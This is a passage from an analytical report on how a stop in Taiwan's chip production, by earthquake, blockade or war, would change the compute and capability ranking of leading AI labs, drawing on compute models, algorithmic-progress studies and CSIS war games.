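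According to the same forum post, China would gain little from capturing Taiwan's plants. One side or the other would probably destroy much of the island's chipmaking capacity in a war. If the buildings survived, China would still need TSMC's engineers, whose knowledge gives the company much of its advantage, and many might leave or refuse to cooperate. A commenter adds that Taiwan imports its lithography machines, which print the circuits. China would need foreign parts and servicing to keep them working, and export controls already restrict sales of the most advanced machines to Chinese companies.

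Capturing finished chips could be more useful. If a quarter of the 4 to 8 million H100e awaiting installation at the end of 2025 had been in Taiwan, an invader that seized them intact would have gained 1 to 2 million H100e, roughly as much as all the compute then inside China. Nobody has published how many chips are on the island at a given time, and the owners might ship them out or destroy them first.

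China might also gain access to Taiwan's production without capturing the plants. The forum post describes a blockade or the seizure of outlying islands as a way to extract concessions, such as looser American export controls or access to TSMC's technology. After such a settlement, TSMC's plants would restart with China as a customer. If the settlement let Chinese developers buy enough chips, they could gain more from it than from several years of Huawei's production.

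### A model in which China draws level

A second forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, reaches a worse result for American labs. It simulates an invasion using OpenBrain and DeepCent, the fictional leading American and Chinese developers in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the development of superhuman AI. In May 2025, OpenBrain performs 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month and DeepCent 7.2 × 10²⁵, about a ninth as many.

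In the model, OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold, so without a war DeepCent would catch up in January 2031. An invasion cuts new American supply by a factor of 12 to 18 but leaves Chinese growth unchanged. DeepCent also absorbs its Chinese rivals in May 2026, and OpenBrain absorbs its American ones right after the invasion. Each merger multiplies the company's compute by 2.5.

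The model then adds up each company's research month by month. In one version, research progress is proportional to the square root of compute, because part of the progress comes from better algorithms. OpenBrain keeps its lead in this version unless DeepCent steals OpenBrain's main AI model. If the theft happens in January 2027, an invasion in March 2026 reduces the American lead to three months, while an invasion in November 2026 leaves a lead of eight months.

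In the other version, AI systems do the research and progress is proportional to compute. If the invasion comes in November 2026 and the American labs merge, the two companies have done equal amounts of research 41 months after the starting date. If the labs do not merge, DeepCent catches up after 33 months. If the invasion comes in March 2026 and the labs merge, DeepCent catches up after 37 months.

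These results depend heavily on China's fivefold growth. Right after a November 2026 invasion, OpenBrain has about five times as much compute as DeepCent. With the published code's slowdown factor of 18, DeepCent passes OpenBrain in about 13 months. If DeepCent's compute only doubled each year after the invasion, with everything else unchanged, it would never catch up. OpenBrain would always have at least 1.8 times as much, because American production in the model starts growing again from its lower level.

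A doubling is closer to current forecasts. The Institute for Progress expected China's compute to grow 1.9-fold in 2027, and that included the rented and smuggled chips that a halt would threaten. Newer data have overtaken several other inputs as well:

- Both invasion dates have passed, and Chinese developers have not merged.
- The United States has about ten times as much compute as there is inside China, on the estimates used for the table above. The model's ratio after both mergers is about five.
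- Merging the five leading American labs at the end of 2025 would have given OpenAI 3.5 times as much compute, rather than 2.5.

The model probably overestimates how many chips American companies would get at first. It assumes that domestic plants would immediately supply them with an amount equal to 5% to 7.5% of the world's pre-halt chip production. But Arizona's wafers still go to Taiwan for packaging, so the true figure could be close to zero for the first year of a blockade. Even with no new American chips, a DeepCent that doubled its compute each year would need more than two years to catch up.

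## The case that software would keep changing the order

Labs could keep improving their models during a halt even if none of them received another chip. Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute. A lab that ranked third by compute could therefore have the best model if it used its chips better than the two above it. On this view, a halt might freeze the ranking by compute, but the ranking by capability, which matters more to customers and governments, could keep changing.

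The ranking by compute already differs from the ranking by capability. Google DeepMind was probably second in compute at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI thought the lab was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which an AI system completes long programming tasks by itself. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet its models score almost as well on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

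A compute lead like OpenAI's is worth only a few points on this scale. An estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) implies that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points. At that rate, OpenAI's 46% lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025 would be worth about 2.5 points if it carried over fully into training. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though some of that gain probably came from extra compute.

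### Better training methods

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year. For the whole training process, one estimate is a factor of 3.5 and another is a factor of 10.

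If every lab improved at the same rate, their order would stay the same. To overtake a rival with more compute, a lab needs methods that are ahead of the rival's by enough time:

lead needed in years = ln(rival's compute ÷ own compute) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in methods)

If methods improve threefold a year, Anthropic could have made up for OpenAI's 1.46-fold advantage in computing power at the end of 2025 by having methods about four months ahead (ln 1.46 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.35 years). It could also catch up gradually, in about two and a half years, if its methods improved 3.5-fold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

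### Serving users with fewer chips

Running a finished model for users, called inference, also takes less compute as software improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, not counting improvements in hardware. The estimate is based on the prices of open-weight models and has a 90% range of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

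At the central rate, a lab that used half its compute to serve users could provide the same service a year later with 16% of its total compute, leaving 84% for research instead of 50%.

But this works only if users are content with the same number of answers at the same quality, which is unlikely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A lab would probably have to use much of the computing power it saved to keep its customers.

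### Moving chips from serving to research

A lab could also free up compute for research by serving fewer users. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the same split held at the end of the year, each half had about 0.87 million H100e. Moving half of the inference compute to R&D would have given R&D 1.31 million H100e, which is 50% more than before and more than Anthropic's entire compute.

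Labs that rent chips can move computing power from serving customers to research, though they can't take chips from a parent company's advertising systems. The move helps most when serving uses a large share of a lab's compute. A lab that used a quarter of its compute for serving would gain 17% more research compute by halving that share. Anthropic's prospectus shows that most of its compute goes to R&D, so it probably has proportionally less to move than OpenAI.

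A lab that cut its service to customers would lose revenue, which at Anthropic is several times what it spends on serving them. A lab that halved its service might lose much less than half its revenue, because its rivals would be short of chips too and it could raise its prices. But OpenAI and Anthropic need that revenue to pay their cloud bills, and customers they turned away might not come back.

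Labs can move chips between jobs quickly, at least within research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a week in August 2026 after new security rules restricted work on its Astra models. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

### Finding better methods takes compute

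The strongest argument against this view is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. If a lab's capacity to run experiments limits its progress, the lab with the most compute will also tend to improve its methods fastest, and software will reinforce the ranking by compute.

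Economists describe the relationship with a production function, which gives the research effort that a lab gets from its compute K and its labour L:

research effort = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

γ is the weight on compute. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. The table shows what happens if γ is one-half, compute is fixed and labour increases.

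| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | None |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. Researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, so a lab with less compute but better researchers could overtake its rivals. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have to wait for experiments. Methods would still improve at σ = 0, but only as fast as the experiments allowed.

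### What labs' past spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If labs can easily substitute compute for employees, they should have bought a lot more compute per employee.

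Whitfill and Wu therefore compared each lab's ratio of research compute to staff with its ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for lasting differences between companies. The slope gives σ, which they estimated at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

Another version of the estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. Testing an idea may require an experiment nearly as large as a frontier model, so this version divides research compute by the compute used to train one. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute was getting cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

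Both results rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI's other R&D used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024, measured by spending. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ would not change, but it would if the true ratio varied over time.

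The first estimate is also less stable than the second, ranging from 0.89 to 2.77 in Whitfill and Wu's other tests. The lowest value would mean that labour and compute are weak complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

A halt would at least stop one source of demand for research compute from growing. Labs have needed more research compute every year just to keep up with the size of their frontier models. If training runs stopped growing, the same amount would still be enough for the same number of near-frontier experiments.

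### Methods that work best at large scale

Some methods save more compute for labs that have more of it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues considered this effect negligible in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it probably accounts for most algorithmic progress.

Researchers trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

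Gundlach and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending this trend to the compute levels of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of that gain when it is measured logarithmically.

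The extrapolation is long, since none of the models had more than 30 million parameters. But if it holds, much of what looked like steady progress in methods came from using the same methods with more compute, and a halt would stop that part. Improvements that don't depend on scale contributed only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year. The next table shows how far ahead each lab's methods would need to be to make up for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, at this rate and at the usual threefold estimate.

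| Lab | Lead needed if methods improve threefold a year | Lead needed if they improve 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 month | 1.1 years |
| Anthropic | 4 months | 4.4 years |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6 months | 6.5 years |
| SpaceXAI | 11 months | 12 years |

The 9% rate is probably too low for a halt, because it leaves out major breakthroughs. The move to Transformers made training about 77 times as efficient even at 2017 compute levels. A lab that found something comparable during a halt, and kept it secret, could overtake any rival. Large labs would have the best chance of finding such a method, since it can look unimpressive in small experiments.

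Larger labs would also gain somewhat more from the same discovery. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 63% each year while the compute of notable models grew about fourfold. At that rate, OpenAI's 46% lead in compute over Anthropic would give it about 14% more benefit from such a method. A lab with ten times the compute of another would gain 2.2 times as much, so the effect matters more between frontier labs and small developers than among the leaders.

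Labs might also look for different methods if their compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to improve small training runs, as academic labs already do.

### Better judgement in place of more chips

Choosing better experiments is one way for labour to replace compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute this can save. It tested 20 AI models on eight AI research tasks and compared them with the best attempts by 24 human experts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every test, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 chip.

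The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could match the experts' score in less than half the chip time. The best multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A multiplier of 2.3 is larger than OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic, but only the difference between the two labs' AI researchers would affect their order. The tasks were also small and easy to check. The models' final scores, as opposed to their speed, doubled only every 14.6 months.

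*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly reports that giving AI research agents much faster chips brought no consistent improvement, because the agents designed their experiments poorly. Both studies suggest that good judgement can be scarcer than compute in small projects. Neither study included experiments near the scale of a frontier model, where Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests that compute matters most.

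### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could supply far more research labour than any lab could hire. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's inference compute could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's models.

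Even 1% of that capacity would equal at least 20,000 researchers. With labour that plentiful, σ would matter even more. Labs could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips if σ is well above 1, but most of the new researchers would be waiting for experiments if it is near zero.

AI agents doing research would also compete with those experiments for chips. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July statement from OpenAI that the share of research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. If agents used 1% of a lab's research compute when that compute stopped growing, and their use kept doubling monthly, they would use all of it within seven months, so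 the lab would have to limit them well before then.

Tadepalli asks whether AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips could make progress speed up by itself. For that to happen, AI systems must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that those tasks don't hold up everything else. They must also become more efficient, because otherwise the same chips can run only the same number of AI researchers. Since new ideas keep getting harder to find, each doubling of total past research effort has to at least double the efficiency of AI researchers.

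Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.1-fold with each doubling of research effort, just above what is needed for progress to keep accelerating. Progress does keep accelerating in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs across their plausible ranges. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so its results would be too optimistic if experiments are the main bottleneck.

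Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favourable result for current systems. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain while its models improved by 16 points, which is a gain of 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point seems to be rising.

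This threshold could determine whether software narrows or widens the gaps between labs. Below it, each lab's progress slows as ideas get harder to find, which gives trailing labs more time to catch up. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if one lab crossed it first, even a small lead could become very large.

### Models that labs have not released

The public ranking could change soon after a halt because labs have models that outsiders haven't seen. OpenAI was still running training experiments on Astra-class models in July and August 2026, and by mid-September GPT-6 Astra led the ECI. If chip deliveries had stopped in August, OpenAI could still have moved up the ranking a month later.

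Releasing a model also takes chips, because the lab has to serve it to users. If the model is expensive to run, a lab with little spare compute might do better to keep it for its own researchers. Rivals would then see its benefits only later, in the models it helped to build. An unreleased model gives a lab a one-time advantage, but the lab would still need better methods or more compute to build the next one.

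### How quickly rivals copy

If every lab eventually learned the same methods, the ranking by capability would move back towards the ranking by compute. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. In cybersecurity skills, they were six to seven months behind.

If methods improve threefold a year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.44 times as much compute, which is almost exactly OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025. Software could therefore change the order of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but it would probably not put SpaceXAI first, since OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. The leading labs may also copy each other in less than four months, because the four-month gap partly reflects how little compute many open-weight developers have.

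Copying lets a lab skip some of the experiments that its rivals had to run. Denain and Wu write that researchers can do this by reading publications, hearing rumours, training on a rival's outputs, or just learning that something is possible. A lab that could safely raise the share of its R&D compute going to final training runs from 10% to 20% would double the size of those runs without new chips.

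The evidence that followers do this is mixed. Final training runs took about 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI. Among developers behind the frontier, the share was about 23% at the Chinese company MiniMax but only 12% at Z.ai. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

During a halt, labs would have more reason to guard their methods, because they could no longer stay ahead by buying more chips. They could stop publishing research, but rivals could still learn from the outputs of any model offered to customers. A lab that reduced customer access to its models to free up chips for research would also make those models harder to copy.

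## How long Taiwan's output could stop: earthquake, blockade and war

How much a lab could gain from a halt depends on how long TSMC's plants in Taiwan stay idle. A stop of a few days would hardly change any lab's compute, but in a longer one, plants outside Taiwan would probably need more than a year to replace even a tenth of 2025's production. After every earthquake since 1999, TSMC has restored most of its output within about a week. A blockade could stop deliveries for months, and a war for years.

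### Earthquakes so far have cost days

An earthquake can stop a chip plant without damaging the building. Staff evacuate, and engineers then have to inspect, clean and recalibrate the tools, as Kuo and Li explain in *Southern Taiwan Earthquake Disrupts Semiconductor Production*. The shaking can also ruin wafers inside the tools, and the plant may lose power.

The earthquake of 21 September 1999 stopped production across TSMC for longer than any other earthquake, and the main problem was electricity. TSMC (1999) reported that standby power had allowed an orderly shutdown of its equipment, but that production needed full power. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC had a quarter of its usual electricity on day 3 and all of it on day 5. Wafer output was 20% of normal on day 5 and 90% on day 8. If output was zero before day 5 and then rose steadily, TSMC lost about six days of production.

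Later restarts were faster. In April 2024, after Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, TSMC had as much as 80% of its capacity running again within 10 hours, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake*. In its annual report, TSMC put its losses at about NT$3 billion after insurance.

A smaller earthquake on 21 January 2025 cost more because its epicentre was closer to the plants in the south. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage but had to scrap some wafers, and it estimated a loss of NT$5.3 billion, or 1.8% of that month's revenue. The upper estimate of the number of wafers affected is 20,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*). If 12% of them were for AI chips, in line with AI chips' share of leading-edge wafers that year, those 2,400 wafers would have yielded about 80,000 H100e, or 0.6% of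 the year's production.

On 27 December 2025 an earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck off Taiwan's north-east coast, and TSMC evacuated staff at Hsinchu (PhoneArena, *TSMC's facilities hit by earthquake at Hsinchu science park in Taiwan*, 2025). The market research firm TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that the shaking damaged furnace parts and wafers at Hsinchu and in central Taiwan. The plants for 2-, 3- and 5-nanometre chips, mostly further south, kept running.

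TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took longer to recover, returning fully to normal a week after a strong earthquake nearby on 28 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026).

#### A direct hit on Tainan or Hsinchu

TSMC's most advanced plants have not yet been close to a very large earthquake. The 2024 earthquake was centred in the mountainous east, far from most chip plants. The January 2025 earthquake shook the Tainan science park at level 5 on Taiwan's intensity scale, but its magnitude was only 6.4.

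Tainan matters most for AI chips at present, because TSMC makes 3- and 5-nanometre chips there. A rupture near Hsinchu would do more harm to the newest 2-nanometre chips, which TSMC makes there and in Kaohsiung. In either case, the length of the stop would depend on what broke:

- **Wafers:** If the shaking ruined every wafer in process, the plants might restart within days but would produce no finished wafers for about 100 days. This assumes one day for each of the roughly 100 layers in an advanced chip.
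- **Tools:** TSMC would have to repair or replace them, which could take weeks or months. After an earthquake in southern Taiwan in February 2016, some wafers were up to 50 days late.
- **Buildings:** Replacing a collapsed plant would take the two to three years that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gives for a new one.

Damage to the power grid could prolong any of these disruptions. According to TSMC, its president F.C. Tseng said in 1999 that the worst case was a much longer disruption if the company could not get full power.

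A single earthquake would probably not stop all of TSMC's main plants, since they are spread along Taiwan's west coast. If Tainan made half of the world's AI processors and lost 100 days of output, the world would lose about 14% of a year's production. TSMC could also recover some of that output elsewhere. It already shifts work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

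### A blockade would stop exports before production

In a blockade, Chinese forces would stop ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan. TSMC's plants would be undamaged, but the company could not export chips or replace the fuel and materials it used. Exports could stop on the first day, but production might continue for weeks.

China could also impose a quarantine, in which its coast guard inspects traffic and Beijing calls this law enforcement. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

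A quarantine might not stop chip exports. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) describe a scenario in which Beijing orders ships and aircraft to stop in China for inspection but promises TSMC's customers that their shipments are safe. A Chinese state fund then offers to buy 51% of TSMC, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taiwan accepts. But most air cargo companies have already suspended flights because of military exercises, so Beijing's assurances might not keep chips moving.

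Air freight is more useful for chips than for fuel. CSIS found that an airlift could replace only a small percentage of Taiwan's normal deliveries, most of which are heavy cargo. Finished AI chips are light for their value, so a few flights could carry out a lot of computing power if China let them through.

#### Eleven days of gas

Taiwan imports more than 97% of its energy, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Its weak point is gas, which supplied nearly 48% of electricity in 2025. The island had 11 days of gas in reserve in March 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*, which also gives the 2025 figure. The legal minimum is due to rise to 14 days in 2027, compared with the roughly two months' supply that Japan holds.

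Coal stocks would last about seven weeks and oil stocks about 150 days, but oil cannot easily replace gas in Taiwan's power plants. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and is unlikely to restart any before 2028.

TSMC uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes an exercise in which China cuts off nearly all of Taiwan's gas imports. According to Fox News, the group concluded that such pressure could halve power generation within weeks and force leaders to choose between supplying hospitals and supplying chipmakers. TSMC would then need almost a fifth of the remaining electricity to run normally. The government would have little reason to supply that much if the chips could not leave the island, although it might provide enough to save the wafers already in process.

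#### Gases and chemicals

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and tools. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). In *Usines de puces électroniques*, Miller warns that a chipmaker needs months to qualify a new helium supplier.

TSMC also depends on a handful of mostly Japanese companies for specialty chemicals and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. It keeps safety stocks and buys from several regions, but it has not published how long the stocks would last. Buying from several regions would help little in a blockade, because every shipment would still have to reach Taiwan.

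### What the closure of Hormuz tested

Taiwan lost its largest source of helium and about a third of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) in 2026, when the war between Iran and the United States and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz. About 86 LNG tankers a month left the strait before the war, and none did in March, according to Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels* (2026). Qatar exported 18 cargoes in the first six months of the war, compared with 509 a year earlier. Traffic rose to 31 tankers in October, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hormuz LNG Traffic Hits Highest in October since Iran War Began* (2026).

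Taiwan bought replacement oil and gas. In March the government had secured gas only until about mid-May. By October the state oil company, CPC, considered its supply of both fuels assured until the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Taiwán afirma que su suministro de gas y petróleo está "asegurado"* (2026). CPC found new suppliers again when fighting blocked a second strait, Bab el-Mandeb, and when bombing cut a Saudi pipeline. This was expensive, and the government proposed an extra NT$415 billion, about $12.9 billion, to stabilise energy prices.

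The crisis has not visibly affected TSMC's output. TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on chip production or sales anywhere in the industry after ten weeks of war. TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose 50.9% from a year earlier to NT$1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

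This is good evidence that TSMC can survive the loss of a major supplier, even of helium. It is much weaker evidence that TSMC could survive a blockade, because sellers in Australia and the United States could still deliver to Taiwan's ports throughout 2026. An 11-day reserve is enough when replacement cargoes are already at sea, but not if the Chinese navy blocks them.

### The CSIS war games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) reports the results of 26 war games that CSIS ran of a blockade set in 2028. China had four possible levels of force: boarding ships with its coast guard, using submarines and mines, attacking openly at sea, or fighting a wider war. Taiwan and the United States also had four, ranging from defending only Taiwan's own waters to striking the Chinese mainland. CSIS fixed the levels in 21 games and let the players escalate as they wished in the other five.

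Each turn covered a week, and a game could run for 20 weeks. Models calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through and how much electricity Taiwan could generate with the fuel they brought. The players saw the results before planning the next week.

CSIS also calculated that if no ships got through, Taiwan's gas would run out after about 10 days and its coal after seven weeks. By week 9, Taiwan could generate only 20% of its normal electricity, enough for emergency services but not for making chips. By week 26, with its oil gone too, it would be down to 16%. With larger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan could still generate 80% in week 8.

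The games suggest that the length of a halt would depend mostly on what the United States did. Taiwan could defeat a coast-guard operation without help. But when China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, China sank 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan. In one game with American escorts, electricity fell to 35% of normal and recovered fully within 20 weeks, but more than 100 merchant ships were lost. Two of the five free-play games ended in general war.

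The CSIS games assumed that ordinary shipping companies would immediately stop sailing to Taiwan, which looks reasonable given that the Strait of Hormuz was empty in March 2026. The results are less reliable on how a blockade would end, because CSIS did not try to predict when either government would give in.

CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* reports that many experts in a separate survey thought China could keep up major operations for at least six months. Halving Taiwan's imports would do serious damage, so China would not need to stop all trade.

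#### Restarting after a blockade

TSMC could probably restart its plants within weeks of getting reliable power, if it had shut them down in an orderly way. It would first ship any finished chips stranded on the island. Deliveries might then fall again, because an AI chip takes about 16 weeks from the start of wafer production to shipment. A six-month blockade could therefore disrupt chip supply for about ten months.

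If a blockade ended in Taiwan's surrender, the plants might restart just as quickly, but Beijing could decide which labs received the chips.

### War could outlast the fighting by years

The fighting in an invasion could end long before TSMC resumed chip production. Most of CSIS's earlier invasion war games covered three to four weeks of fighting, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. In that time, bombs or missiles could destroy plants, and attacks on the power grid could shut down those that survived.

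Taiwan might also disable the plants itself. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason consider sabotage more credible than blowing up the buildings, which would hurt Taiwan's morale and economy and probably not deter Beijing. Sabotage could target a few critical items, such as the masks that carry each chip's circuit pattern, and leave most of a plant intact. If Taiwan won the war, it could repair a sabotaged plant sooner than it could rebuild a demolished one.

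The plants would also need their staff. Yadav and Reason consider an evacuation of key engineers unlikely, because it would work only if someone correctly identified the irreplaceable ones and they were willing to return if needed. Engineers who stayed might deliberately work badly, and Collins and Erickson argue that even a little of this could ruin output, because TSMC's methods require great precision.

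Foreign suppliers could also halt production at a captured plant, especially the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines need constant maintenance. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on foreign suppliers. Remaining stocks and spare parts might keep some production lines running for a while, though probably not the most advanced ones.

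An embargo might not last. Yadav and Reason doubt that countries would keep up sanctions that hurt their own economies, and Collins and Erickson see the same danger if China took control of TSMC without a war. If suppliers returned, captured plants might resume production much sooner than destroyed ones, but American labs would get no chips from them unless Beijing agreed to sell.

#### Why estimates of rebuilding time differ

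The shortest estimate, about 20 months, is roughly how long it has taken to build a new plant in Taiwan in peacetime. It assumes that builders, power, tools and experienced staff are all available. Wei's estimate of two to three years for one plant is more cautious.

After finishing a plant's building, a chipmaker still has to install and tune the equipment, which takes time even without a war. TSMC had finished construction of its second Arizona plant by April 2026, at least 14 months before it planned to start volume production there.

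Estimates of many years assume that TSMC would have to replace several sites at once. Yadav and Reason cite a 2022 estimate that TSMC owned half of all ASML's machines. If a war destroyed them, ASML would have to replace them while its other customers were also trying to expand. TSMC's engineers and Taiwanese suppliers might be dead, abroad or under Chinese control, and investors might refuse to pay for plants on an island that China could attack again.

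AI chip production could recover before the rest of the chip industry. AI chips use only a small share of the world's leading-edge wafers, so TSMC could restore the 2025 supply of AI processors by rebuilding a small part of its wafer capacity, but it would also have to rebuild most of its advanced packaging capacity.

### How likely each trigger is

Earthquakes often interrupt TSMC's production, and three did so between April 2024 and December 2025. But none has stopped most of its output for much more than a week in the 27 years since the 1999 earthquake. That record is too short to show that longer stops are very rare. At 95% confidence, it rules out only a yearly chance above about 10%.

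There is no comparable record for a blockade or war. In 2023, Collins and Erickson called a forced takeover of TSMC without an invasion unlikely. In July 2025, Cancian described war with China as unlikely but possible, and took no position on how likely Chinese military action was.

American officials often cite 2027 because Xi Jinping reportedly told China's armed forces to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by then. That instruction does not mean China has decided to attack. Swift said at the CSIS launch that the date had drawn too much attention and that he had been just as worried about the years before it. In July 2026, the American senator Tammy Duckworth warned that China might choose an economic blockade in 2028, according to a Focus Taiwan headline.

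In May 2026 Taiwan's government was organising its first joint exercise in escorting fuel tankers through a blockade. But two months later its economics ministry rejected a warning by Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

A blockade would not necessarily lead to an invasion. Eric Heginbotham, who co-wrote the CSIS study, told FlightGlobal that China would lose too many ships and aircraft in one operation to attempt the other. A blockade would also give Taiwan and its allies weeks to prepare for an invasion.

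The ranges below are rough judgements, based on this evidence, of how long the supply of new AI chips from Taiwan would be severely reduced.

| Trigger | Short case | Long case | What would decide the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Less than a day to about a week | About 100 days if a site loses its wafers, or two to three years if its plants collapse | Distance from the leading-edge plants, damage to tools and the power supply |
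| Quarantine or blockade | No halt if China lets chips through, otherwise several weeks | Six months or more of blockade, then up to four months before newly made chips ship | American intervention, fuel stocks and the terms of a settlement |
| War | Several months if the plants, staff and suppliers remain available | Two to three years for the first replacement plants, and many years for full output | Physical damage, sabotage, loss of engineers, access to foreign tools and who controls the island |

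## How credit and government orders would redistribute chips

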